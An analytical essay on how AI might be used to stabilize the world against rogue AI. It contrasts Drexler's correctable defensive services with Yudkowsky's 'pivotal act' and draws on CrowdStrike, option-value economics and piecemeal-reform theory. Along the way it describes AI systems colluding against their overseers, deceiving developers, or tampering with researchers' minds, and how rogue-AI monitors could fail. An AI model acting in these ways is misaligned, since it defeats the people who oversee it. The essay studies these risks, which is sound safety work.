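# Stabilizing the world with AI: many correctable steps or one decisive act

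## Two proposals for using AI to make the world safe from rogue AI

Many AI safety researchers work on alignment, the problem of building an AI system that does what its developers intend. Some have also asked how people should use a powerful aligned system, if a developer builds one, to protect the world from worse systems that others build later. The goal is stabilization, a state of the world in which a hostile or malfunctioning AI cannot cause a global catastrophe.

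Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky have made very different proposals for using AI to make the world safe from rogue AI. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wants to build up defenses using AI systems that each do limited jobs under human direction. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, thinks it will take one large intervention that removes the danger by itself. Much of the appeal of Drexler's approach is that people could notice and correct mistakes along the way, whereas a single act seems to allow no second try. How far this contrast holds depends on the details of the proposals, neither of which quite fits its usual label.

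### Why one safe AI is not enough

A laboratory that aligns its own AI does not stop other laboratories from building misaligned AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that the chips for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, are everywhere, and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He therefore expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker groups. An agreement among all the large developers to hold back would, he argues, only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. He does not derive his rough figures of two years and five developers, but the argument holds as long as the number of capable developers keeps growing.

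Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about a great deal, but both think that something has to protect the world from AI systems that their builders got wrong, or built to do harm. Drexler (2025) argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that a guarantee that one system will behave well would not make the world safe, because other people who deploy AI may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious. He concludes that "Stable AI safety requires stable defense." The two men differ over what that protection is and what sort of AI could produce it.

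### Drexler's defensive services

The gradual proposal comes from section 32 of Drexler (2019), *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Most of the report argues against picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. Drexler instead describes a world of AI services, systems that each perform bounded tasks on request. A translation service, for example, can translate a text well without making long-term plans. Because one of the services is developing new services, the collection could grow to cover nearly any task, at a level far above human ability, without anybody having to build one agent that pursues a long-term goal. Developers might build such agents anyway, but progress would not depend on them.

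If services reach a superhuman level before dangerous agents exist, people can use the services to prepare. Drexler argues for that order from the direction of AI research, where increasingly automated development produces systems for particular tasks. He writes that this pattern "will (or readily could)" scale up, which leaves open whether developers will follow that order even if they can. He later conceded that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, made general agents look easier to reach than he had thought.

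Drexler argues that preparation could help even against an adversary much smarter than any human. He draws on a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's definition, an agent has a "superpower" in an area such as hacking, strategy or technology development only if its abilities there substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. Drexler points out that even a highly capable agent has no superpower if everyone else has comparable tools. An agent that could overrun the present world might therefore fail in a world that equally capable systems already defend.

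He lists four things that such a world would need:

1. Design contests come before deployment. Some AI systems play a "red team" that invents attacks, and others play a "blue team" that designs defenses. The simulations can assume physics that favors the attacker, while giving the defender an enormous advantage in resources, since the point is to find defenses that hold with a wide margin. A thorough search would call for designs approaching everything that an attacker could ever build.
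2. Security services go into place ahead of the threat. They embody the results of the contests, and they have more physical and computing resources than they should need.
3. Physical surveillance continues from then on. It has to collect enough information to put a reliable ceiling on what untrustworthy actors could physically do.
4. Physical security measures continue as well, with enough resources to head off threats. Crude measures might require forceful intervention or tight limits on the resources that people may hold. Drexler presumes that better design would permit milder ones.

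The services are meant to be strictly defensive. Many current defenses rely on offensive weapons, as nuclear deterrence does, so one country's protection looks like a threat to its neighbors and they arm in response. Strategists call this the security dilemma. Drexler imagines impartial services that keep everyone physically secure, whatever hostile actors want. He also thinks people could have such services without first solving AGI alignment, because designing and running security policies is a different task from optimizing the world as a single agent.

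He calls all of this "only an abstract sketch". It assumes that nobody interferes while the builders prepare. It leaves open who would set the security policies, how they would be enforced, how different legal systems would coexist, and what would convince powerful governments that the arrangement is in their interest. The four items give a rough order of work, from design contests through deployment to continuing operation, but section 32 doesn't describe a procedure for people to approve each stage or explain what they should do if a deployed defense turns out to be a mistake.

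Drexler later supplied some of the missing parts in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which divides a large undertaking into roles. AI models compete to propose plans, and humans choose among them with advice from other AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialized agents then carry out the chosen plan as incremental tasks, each with a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan. Drexler gives building a stable defense as an example of an undertaking that suits this scheme. He adds in a footnote that sensible plans include plans for their own revision, so "corrigibility" (roughly, staying open to correction) is "inherent, not a challenge." This is probably the clearest statement of the idea that the gradual route leaves room to fix mistakes, but it applies only to plans. People can revise a plan quickly, but doing so doesn't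 remove the machines they already deployed under the old one.

Drexler's later essays also suggest that this could happen quickly. In the scenario in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (Drexler, 2024), governments keep competing for now while analysts quietly prepare alternatives. As uncertainty grows about who would win, the old consensus breaks down, and the rival powers turn together to defensive systems that each can verify. He thinks credible timelines for the change in military posture might be years rather than decades, and that realistic scenarios might shorten it to months. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of his essays, likewise describes rapid, coordinated deployment at a scale that would make attack pointless. Drexler's proposal is therefore gradual in how it divides the work into tasks, but it does not envisage decades of trial and error.

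### The decisive act

A decisive act is one large intervention meant to end the danger by itself. The AI safety literature calls it a "pivotal act", and the standard definition comes from an entry Yudkowsky wrote for an online encyclopedia of alignment that has since closed. The entry originally covered any event, good or bad, that would make a large difference a billion years later, so an AI wiping out humanity counted as "pivotal". Researchers mostly wanted a word for the good events, so in late 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, narrowed the definition to actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers now use the term for events that upset the current "gameboard" by securing a win or making one far more likely, and they call the bad events existential catastrophes.

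Yudkowsky called the definition "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching it. He worried, for example, that someone with a grant to work on AI safety would write a paper about self-driving vehicles and unemployment among truckers because he knew he could finish it. Asked why the paper matters, this person would reply that unemployment could slow economic growth, which could make countries more hostile, which would make an AI arms race harder to avoid. Even if every step in that argument were true, the paper would be nowhere near pivotal. Curing cancer would be good, but it would not be pivotal either, because it would not change the danger from AI.

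The entry illustrates the threshold for a pivotal act with a deck of cards dealt until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic. Slowing the deal by one percent changes nothing important. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal, while raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal. In one example, an AI scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs the scans at ten thousand times normal speed, giving the researchers decades or centuries of unhurried work on alignment while little time passes outside. They might still fail, but the odds would have changed completely.

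This definition depends only on the size of the effect, and leaves open the number of steps and their speed. The older version of the entry listed, among its borderline cases, a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies, which is fairly close to Drexler's permanent surveillance and enforcement. The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses a separate term, "pivotal process", for reaching the same outcome through many acts by many people and institutions. The insistence on one act comes from Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for "some single very large thing" that stops everyone else from building a destructive one. He does not believe that an AI weak enough to be harmless could do this.

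Yudkowsky's stock example is "burn all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which developers train and run most large AI systems, and without them the next laboratory could not catch up. He says he does not advocate this. The AI would have to direct nanomachines, or tiny robots, to find chips all over the world in a complicated and open environment, which would make it needlessly hard to align. He uses the example because he thinks people will not currently discuss any real candidate in public, and because it mildly overstates the power that a real candidate would need. He also uses it to test proposals for safe AI. If the proposed AI could not do anything about as hard as destroying every GPU on Earth, he expects somebody else to destroy the world a few months or years later.

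The two proposals are awkward to compare because Drexler describes the defenses but leaves open how to reach them, while Yudkowsky insists that a decisive act is necessary but declines to say what it would be.

The alternative that Drexler criticized in 2019, at the end of section 32, is an AGI that takes control of the world and optimizes the future according to human values. He objected that nobody could define those values in a generally acceptable way or build a system that people would trust with the job, and that powerful actors would strike first against an attempted takeover. The objections about values and trust apply much less to a decisive act in Yudkowsky's sense, which is one limited task, after which the AI need not govern anything. The danger of a first strike is harder to dismiss, because a government that learned of a plan to destroy its chips would have strong reasons to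 stop it.

### The 2022 exchange

In 2022 Drexler and Yudkowsky argued the matter directly, in the comments under a post by Drexler. The post addressed the worry that several superintelligent systems set to check one another would instead collude against humans. Drexler thinks people can prevent this by giving the systems different roles, different information and few channels of communication. Yudkowsky replied that twenty entities much smarter than their makers would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it. He allowed that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but he considers the decisive question to be what anyone would do with those systems that would "flip the tables" strongly enough to keep stronger ones from destroying the world "six months later".

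Drexler agreed that this was the key question and thought he had at least the outline of an answer. Systems that Yudkowsky calls weak can still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and red-team/blue-team testing, which all have limits on time and resources. People could use these systems to develop and deploy the physical basis of a defensively stable world, and some of the technologies might arrive quite fast. The defenders would move first, and could gather as many resources as they liked and limit what future adversaries could get. Drexler described this as "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor" rather than flipping it. Stronger systems could then plan whatever they wanted, but their plans would have little effect.

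Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He would rather build a single AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and one use of it, and never about programmers, other minds or the design of AI. If it began to reason about minds, an alarm would go off and the developers would shut down that whole line of research. He still expected this plan to fail, but considered it much safer than a set of AIs that spy on one another, because those AIs would have to think about deception constantly. Another participant accepted that Drexler's task-bound systems could do the work, but doubted that careful developers would have them before less careful ones built something more general, unless the careful side had perhaps a hundred times the resources.

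Both proposals include some protection against error. Yudkowsky relies on an alarm that stops the project before the act, while stopping is still possible. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that once people are running systems powerful enough to kill everyone, they can no longer learn from a sufficiently catastrophic mistake. Drexler relies on simulated contests beforehand and, in his later account, on people making choices and revising plans throughout deployment. As described, his approach gives people more chances to catch a mistake. But his reply to Yudkowsky was about how strong the defenses would be, and strong defenses could also be hard to change if they turned out to be a mistake. The exchange did not settle which approach leaves more room for mistakes.

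## What makes a step reversible or correctable

The gradual route is attractive largely because people expect to be able to undo a bad step, but "undo" can mean several things. Suppose a regulator learns that a new drug damages the liver. It can stop sales, so that no new patients start taking the drug, and recall the packets already in people's homes. Doctors may be able to restore the patients' livers to their earlier state or, failing that, repair some of the damage with treatment or a transplant. Even if the regulator stops sales and recalls every packet within a week, some patients may still be ill for life.

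When the step is a new defense against AI, people may likewise be able to do some of these things but not others: stop it, withdraw it, restore the earlier state of the world, or repair the damage. A step is reversible if people can restore the earlier state without unacceptable expense or harm. It is correctable if they can stop or repair its bad effects, even if they can't restore the earlier state. Correctability is easier to achieve, and it is probably more useful for stabilization, because people who find a fault in a defense will usually want a better defense rather than a return to a world without defenses against rogue AI.

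Reversibility and correctability come in degrees. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs only one way. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it can't go back and use the land for something else that May. He suggests asking how much it would cost to reverse an effect, instead of whether anyone can. In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, Verbruggen (2013) defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's performance. He judges it by how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the decision, and whether something else can replace what was lost.

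A step is easier to correct when whatever it destroys has a close substitute. A destroyed data center can be replaced with another, but people killed by a malfunctioning defense have no substitute. Sunstein makes a similar point about extinct species, which he thinks people value as unique things rather than as equivalent to some sum of money. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy was enough. This could easily happen with the permanent surveillance in Drexler's plan, because a government can take down its sensors in public, but its neighbors would have trouble confirming that it had deleted the recordings.

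### The CrowdStrike update

In July 2024 a faulty update to Falcon, a program sold by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, crashed millions of computers. Falcon runs on customers' machines and watches for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon program in stages, first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent out small configuration files describing new patterns of attack. These files had to arrive quickly to be useful, and CrowdStrike did not release them in stages.

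According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released a faulty configuration file at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Windows machines that connected after that were not affected. The company withdrew the file faster than any government is likely to withdraw a weapon or a law.

Withdrawing the file took little more than an hour, but it did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts their number at 8.5 million, less than one percent of all Windows machines. A crashed computer could recover by itself if it restarted and stayed online long enough to download the good file. If it crashed again first, somebody had to repair it by hand, and might also need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers and other experts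 to help. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22, and by its own count more than 97 percent of its Windows installations were back online by July 24 and about 99 percent by July 29, about ten days after the outage began.

Restoring the machines did not repair all the harm either. TRT World's *Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M Windows devices* (2024) describes grounded flights, broadcasters forced off air, and customers who could not reach healthcare or banking services. Fixing a computer a week later does not undo a missed medical appointment. Criminals also exploited the confusion, and CrowdStrike warned of a fake recovery manual and a fake Falcon update that carried malicious software.

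The repairs took so long mainly because the crashing machines couldn't stay online to download the corrected file, which CrowdStrike had ready. A fault in an AI-run defense could block its own correction on a larger scale if the defense controlled the communications or electricity that people needed to shut it down. Anyone who wants a step to be correctable should therefore check that the means of correcting it would still work if the step failed.

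CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake that had been in the program since February. The company had added a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and the first rules released, the 21st field held a wildcard, a setting that matches anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value. One of the new rules on July 19 required a specific match in that field. The program read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's software for checking new files had passed the file with this rule because it was also written as if the program supplied 21 values.

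Between March and April CrowdStrike had released four rules of this type without trouble, and it later listed those successes among its reasons for trusting the July release. But none of the four had used the faulty part of the program, so their success didn't show that it worked. A long record of successful small steps can be much weaker evidence than it looks if none of the steps tests the part that is faulty.

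CrowdStrike has since added tests for every field. It now releases each configuration file to a small group of machines first, monitors them, and then either widens the release or withdraws it. Customers also have more control over when they receive the files. Releasing in stages would probably have kept the July failure small, because the machines crashed visibly and almost at once. Staging would help less with a fault that took months to appear.

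### What an irreversible choice costs

A step that people can't undo takes away their chance to decide later, with better information, and this loss is easy to overlook. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, introduced this idea to environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher considered a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to loggers. If the authorities preserve it, they can still log it if they later learn that the timber is worth more, but if they log it and later learn that people badly wanted the forest, they can't get it back. So the authorities should count the lost choice against logging, and it may be worth giving something up to wait.

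Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the basic model, which has two periods. The authorities choose in the first period whether to develop the land, and the uncertainty about future benefits disappears at the start of the second. If they developed the land in the first period, they have no choice left in the second. If they waited, they can choose whichever option has turned out to be better. Write D for the later benefit of developing the land and P for the later benefit of preserving it, both unknown at first, and E for an average over everything that might happen. For people who have waited, the value of learning before they choose is

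E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The left-hand term is their average payoff if they learn the truth before choosing, and the right-hand term is their average payoff if they must choose knowing only the averages. The difference is never negative, because people who learn the truth can still make the choice they would have made without it. This is true even if they don't dislike risk.

To apply this to AI, imagine a government that can switch on an AI-run defensive system but could never switch it off again. The system is worth +100 if it is sound and −100 if it has a serious flaw, and the government thinks it has a 60 percent chance of being sound. Doing nothing is worth 0. The numbers are invented, but they make the structure easy to follow:

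- If the government acts now, it can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.
- If it waits a year, tests will reveal the truth. It will then switch on a sound system and gain 100, or leave a flawed one off and gain nothing, which comes to 60 on average. Counting next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, waiting is worth 54.

Acting now looks acceptable by itself, since 20 is better than nothing, but waiting is worth 34 more. Waiting a year without learning anything would be worth only 18 (90 percent of 20), so the delay reduces the value by 2. Learning the truth adds 36, which leaves a net gain of 34. Economists have used "option value" for both the 36 and the 34. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning for someone who has kept the choice open (36) from the net value of keeping it open (34).

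The whole gain from waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to gather new information as conditions for this kind of option value. If the government would learn nothing from the tests, it should act now and take the 20, since it would only face the same gamble a year later if it waited. People who want to delay a defensive system should therefore be able to say what they expect to find out, and how.

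### When waiting is irreversible too

The example has so far assumed that the year of waiting is safe, but a rogue AI might cause a catastrophe during that year. Suppose this happens with probability q, has a value of −100, and leaves no later chance to use the system. Waiting is then worth 54 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, or 54 − 154q. This falls below 20, the value of acting now, when q exceeds 34/154, or about 22 percent. Above that level the government should switch the system on now, even though it can't undo the decision and has a 40 percent chance of regretting it.

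Environmental economists have faced this objection too. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) studied pollutants that build up over time. He found that uncertainty is a reason to emit less today, since the damage may be permanent, but also a reason to spend less on pollution-control equipment, since the money can't be recovered if the equipment turns out to be unnecessary. A government deciding when to build defenses against AI has the same problem. If it waits, it may suffer an attack it can't recover from, but if it builds early, it may spend a large sum it can't recover on defenses against the wrong threat.

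Sunstein concludes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". One of his examples is nuclear power, which can help to limit climate change but may cause lasting harm of its own. In an earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommends that regulators pay for an option to prevent irreversible harm later, and separately that they take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. Neither principle settles the choice between acting and waiting on AI, because both courses could end in a catastrophe that nobody can reverse. The answer depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side, and the break-even point moves a long way when those figures change:

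| Version of the example | Acting now | Waiting, with no danger | Acting now is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 20 | 54 | 22% |
| The tests have only a half chance of revealing the truth | 20 | 36 | 12% |
| A catastrophe while waiting costs 1,000 | 20 | 54 | 3% |
| That catastrophe and a flawed system each cost 1,000 | −340 | 54 | 37% |
| The government can withdraw a flawed system, and the mistake costs 20 in all | 52 | 54 | 1% |

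People who fear rogue AI much more than a botched defense will favor the 3 percent row and want to act early. People who think a botched defense could be just as bad will prefer the 37 percent row. The arithmetic doesn't determine who is right, but it does show that irreversibility alone doesn't rule out a step.

The last row is the most favorable to Drexler's gradual route. When the government can withdraw a flawed system at a cost of only 20, acting now is worth almost as much as waiting, because the government can try the system and withdraw it if it doesn't work. But that cost has to include the harm the system does before anyone notices the flaw and any harm that remains after the withdrawal. In the CrowdStrike case, withdrawing the file took little effort, and nearly all the damage was of these two kinds. The row also assumes that somebody notices the flaw.

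The example also favors a large act over a small one by assuming that acting now removes the danger q completely, as a decisive act is supposed to do. One modest step in a long program would remove only part of it, so the danger of delay is a weaker argument for rushing any particular step than for speeding up the whole program.

### Large steps and irreversible steps

The size of a step doesn't determine whether people can reverse it, either for a minor deployment or for a single act that changes the whole world. Losing a wisdom tooth, in Sunstein's example, is irreversible but hardly matters. The CrowdStrike release was not released in stages, as a new version of the program would have been, because it was only a routine configuration file. People had judged the step by its size and gave it less scrutiny, even though it could crash the same machines.

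Yudkowsky's stock example of a decisive act, burning all the GPUs in the world, is enormous but partly reversible. If the factories and the engineers survived, companies could make the chips again, at great expense. But nothing could reverse or correct the deaths if a hospital's computers failed or a war broke out over the attack.

If companies can rebuild the burned chips, the danger from AI comes back too, which is a further difficulty for anyone who wants a decisive act to be reversible. Whoever burned the chips would have to keep destroying new ones or use the interval to do something more lasting. An act that ends the danger for good must have some effect that later people can't easily undo, or one of them could restart it. Other parts of the act don't have to be permanent. For example, a ban on dangerous AI might need to last, but people could still repair or replace the machines that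 enforced it.

A decisive act can also give people more time to look for mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example, the fifty scanned researchers would think so fast that one day in the outside world would give them about 27 years to check their work. They might find errors that would go unnoticed in a hurried series of small steps, even if each step had a formal review.

However, the extra time comes only after the act. The researchers could check each step they proposed to take next, but the developers would already have had to trust the AI that built the scanner and ran the scans. If that AI had altered the researchers' minds, decades of careful work might be worthless, and the researchers might be unable to tell. The act would also be hard to reverse. The developers could pause the scans, but deleting them might amount to killing fifty people.

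Small steps can have the opposite problem, where each is modest but their combined effect is very hard to reverse. Greenhouse gases are the standard example. Sunstein discusses an argument by the judge Richard Posner that because these gases accumulate, their concentration keeps rising even if yearly emissions hold steady or fall somewhat. Some of the gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. No single year's emissions commit the world to a much hotter climate, so a regulator who reviewed each year separately could approve every year's emissions.

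A program of AI defenses could build up in a similar way. Each new service might be easy to remove while the others can provide what it did, yet the whole collection might be nearly impossible to remove, especially if the program is easier to expand than to cut back. People who approve these services one at a time would need to ask how hard it would be to undo all of them together, and ask again as the program grows.

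## The argument for many small steps, premise by premise

Being able to reverse a step is not enough. People also have to find the mistake, understand it, and still have time to act. The argument for the gradual route therefore relies on several claims at once:

1. Each step risks little.
2. If a step contains an error, the error shows before people build much on top of it.
3. People can judge the step, both when they approve it and when they see its results.
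4. People can undo the step or repair its effects.
5. There is enough time to do all this before a rogue AI causes a catastrophe.

If all five premises hold, a program of small steps will probably reach a well-defended world without an irreparable mistake on the way. A hypothetical example illustrates what happens when one fails. A government uses an AI service that watches data centers for rogue AI and cuts the power when it finds any. The government starts with one data center and adds the others over several years.

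The first step may risk more than it seems to. If that data center runs the records of every hospital in the region, a false alarm could kill people. An error may also stay hidden. If the service can't recognize one kind of rogue AI, and no AI of that kind appears for five years, the government may have connected every data center and scrapped its older security systems before anyone finds out. Officials may see the service's decisions but be unable to tell good ones from bad ones, so their approval adds little except delay. If they can't undo or repair a step, they can't correct a mistake even after they find it. And if there isn't enough time, the attack comes while half the data centers are still unprotected, or the officials start skipping reviews to finish sooner.

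Meeting one premise can also make another harder to meet. Waiting for errors to show and reviewing each step carefully both take time. Smaller steps put less at stake each time but require more reviews, so either the program takes longer or each step gets less attention.

### Popper and Lindblom

The philosopher Karl Popper defended this way of thinking about reform long before the debate about AI, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He opposed "utopian" social engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, and recommended "piecemeal" social engineering instead. Piecemeal reformers pick an urgent evil, such as unemployment, and change one institution at a time. If a new health insurance scheme goes wrong, Popper argued, it does limited damage and a government can adjust it fairly easily.

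In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper put more weight on learning. Reformers who change one thing can compare what they expected with what happened. A government that changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result. He also thought that such a government would tend to silence critics, who are its best source of information about its mistakes.

Popper's case depends on steps that can do only limited harm. A step in an AI defense program might instead have a small chance of doing enormous harm, and people could easily call both kinds of step low-risk. A parliament can amend a bad insurance scheme after a year of complaints, but if a step could kill millions of people, somebody has to catch the error before the harm occurs. The argument for small steps with AI therefore depends much more on the other four premises than Popper's did.

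A serious objection to piecemeal reform is that institutions depend on one another, so a reform may have different effects alone than alongside others. *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, made this precise for economic policy. It showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting more of the other conditions can make things worse. Suppose a monopoly pollutes a river. It keeps output low to keep prices high, which also limits the pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly but doesn't tax pollution, the new competitors will produce more and pollute more. Both reforms together might have been an improvement, but a reformer who tried only the first would see a dirtier river and might conclude that competition was a mistake. In the same way, people who build defenses that work only in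 combination could try one alone and wrongly conclude that it was a mistake.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar position by looking at how officials make policy. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that officials can't follow the textbook method of ranking all their values, listing every option and predicting every consequence. They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, pick one that enough people accept, and adjust it later. Lindblom thought this was often the better method. Officials can use their experience of earlier steps to predict the effects of the next one, they avoid large changes whose effects nobody can predict, and they can often correct an error fairly quickly. He also expected most interests to have somebody looking out for them, so an official who overlooks a harmful effect will hear about it from the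 people it hurts.

Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, replied in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964) that this works only if existing policies are broadly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the means of dealing with it changes much. Otherwise, experience of the last step is a poor guide to the next. Rogue AI seems to fail the conditions about change, because both the threat and the defenders' tools change as AI improves. Lindblom later pointed out that a rapid series of small changes can transform a system faster than an occasional large reform. This answers the charge of inertia well, but moving faster doesn't stop the experience from going out of date.

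People disagree about whether experience with today's AI will apply to tomorrow's. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) that many disagreements about AI safety stem from whether people expect AI to change smoothly, even if steeply, or in true jumps. If change is smooth, there will be systems between the harmless and the lethal, such as an AI that tries to deceive people but is bad at it. Developers could test a model for deception throughout its training and slow down or stop when its scores began to climb steeply. They would probably get more than one try at alignment. If AI jumps from harmless to lethal, developers may learn almost nothing about the lethal version by testing the harmless one. Kulveit thinks much of Yudkowsky's pessimism in *AGI Ruin* rests on expecting such jumps.

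Smooth change would make the second premise much more plausible, but Kulveit warns that it would not guarantee safety. He can imagine people aligning individual human-level systems almost perfectly and still ending up powerless, in a world they no longer understand. They might have approved every step with good reason and still dislike the result.

### Critch's pivotal processes

Andrew Critch argues against a single act on different grounds, mainly who would carry it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he criticizes the idea that the first laboratory to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that somebody would probably build an unsafe one eventually if the world let every project continue. But he doesn't think it follows that one laboratory has to stop the others.

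Critch expects a company to develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. The company can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, or had not found them worrying, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. No single group would have to do all the work or make all the judgments. This would help with two of the premises, because more people would judge the steps and the steps could start earlier.

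Critch also thinks that merely planning a decisive act does harm. Rival laboratories that learn of the plan may fear for their property and even their safety, and take more risks to get to AGI first. The laboratory planning the act has to hire people willing to attack other companies, and these people may not trust one another. If they get a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Critch does want humanity to be able to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example with electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build that capability.

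One commenter answered that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. On this view, people who favor a decisive act may doubt that anyone can persuade governments or the United Nations to act, which isn't a logical mistake. Another commenter said that a plan that needs less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. Critch's plan needs less from the AI than Yudkowsky's does, but much more from politics.

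Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch described an "AI immune system" as an example of what many institutions might achieve together. The whole internet would become much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed different parts. He argues that the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and more practical because it would alarm fewer people. He admits that it would require solving many hard coordination problems, and he doesn't predict success.

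Dividing the work among many institutions does not necessarily divide it into small, correctable steps. Twenty governments could switch on their emitters on the same morning, while a single laboratory could proceed through fifty cautious stages. With more institutions, more people can object, as Lindblom hoped. But if the institutions have to agree before they change anything, they may be slower than one laboratory to fix a mistake.

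### Vague processes and frightening acts

Yudkowsky replied to Critch in the comments under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He asked how the system would monitor every computer in the world, what violence countries would face if they refused, and who would control the weapons. He called the people running the emitters a world dictatorship. He explained that he had used "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank that such things are scary. A proposal can sound milder than another just because its author hasn't said how people would carry it out, and nobody can compare the two until the milder one is equally specific.

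This is a fair criticism of the immune system, which would need extensive monitoring and someone to decide when to fire. But Critch did not propose a dictatorship, and states might run such a system under a treaty. Yudkowsky's position is open to the same complaint, because he won't name a real candidate for the decisive act and readers therefore can't compare its risks with those of Critch's system.

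Other commenters tried to supply some of the missing details. One, "anonymousaisafety", described a monitoring system in which a group of computers inspects internet traffic and reports anything suspicious to an isolated supervisor. Humans review each alert before anyone acts. Even if nobody hacked this system, it could fail to recognize a rogue AI. Another commenter replied that an imprecise detector would either shut down nearly everything or let rogue AI through. A precise detector would be better, but its builders would either have to get a very difficult task right without later updates or risk a rogue AI attacking the people and software that produce them.

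That last problem is awkward for the gradual route because people would use updates to correct the detector. CrowdStrike accidentally crashed its customers' computers with an update, and an attacker could use such an update channel to do harm on purpose. Builders can protect the channel, for instance by requiring several people to approve each change, but this also slows legitimate corrections.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different objection in the discussion of Critch's proposal. A plan can be "safer" because it is less likely to cause a disaster, or because a disaster from any cause is less likely to happen after it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked some testing. Bensinger thought this reduced the risk of harm from the tests, but that the lack of testing did much more harm.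 Similarly, a slow program could avoid causing a catastrophe but leave the world exposed to one, which is the worry behind the fifth premise.

Bensinger was glad to have processes on the list and thought people should choose one if it turned out to be the most likely to succeed. But he worried that extra steps and actors would obscure which part of a plan was supposed to save the world, making flaws harder to spot. His worry complicates the third premise. Dividing a plan into pieces usually makes each piece easier to judge, but reviewers who each see only one piece may not notice that the whole plan fails as a defense.

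### Whether "pivotal act" draws a false line

The term "pivotal act" has caused some of the disagreement. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), the forum writer Raemon complained that people were using it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A delay meets Yudkowsky's definition only if somebody uses the time to achieve something lasting.

Kulveit replied that researchers might do better to stop using the term. He thought it artificially divided a continuous range of actions and encouraged people to look for heroic ones. He drew a comparison with nuclear power plants, which engineers make safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defense, so that one failure doesn't lead to another. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down safely, but engineers don't make plants safe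 that way.

Bensinger answered that people can't use general rules about complex systems to determine whether they are facing an exception. He considers AGI a new kind of event, and he doesn't expect any smooth process to lead to a good future without major deliberate actions. Kulveit guessed that acts planned as pivotal had perhaps a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution, whereas Bensinger thought they held most of humanity's hope. Neither derived his estimate from evidence, and Kulveit doubted that their discussion would get far because their starting assumptions were so different.

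The power plant example supports Kulveit's argument less than it first seems to. The plant's engineers had decades of experience with reactors that mostly behaved alike, and they could study accidents afterward. Kulveit and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI defenders will have similar advantages.

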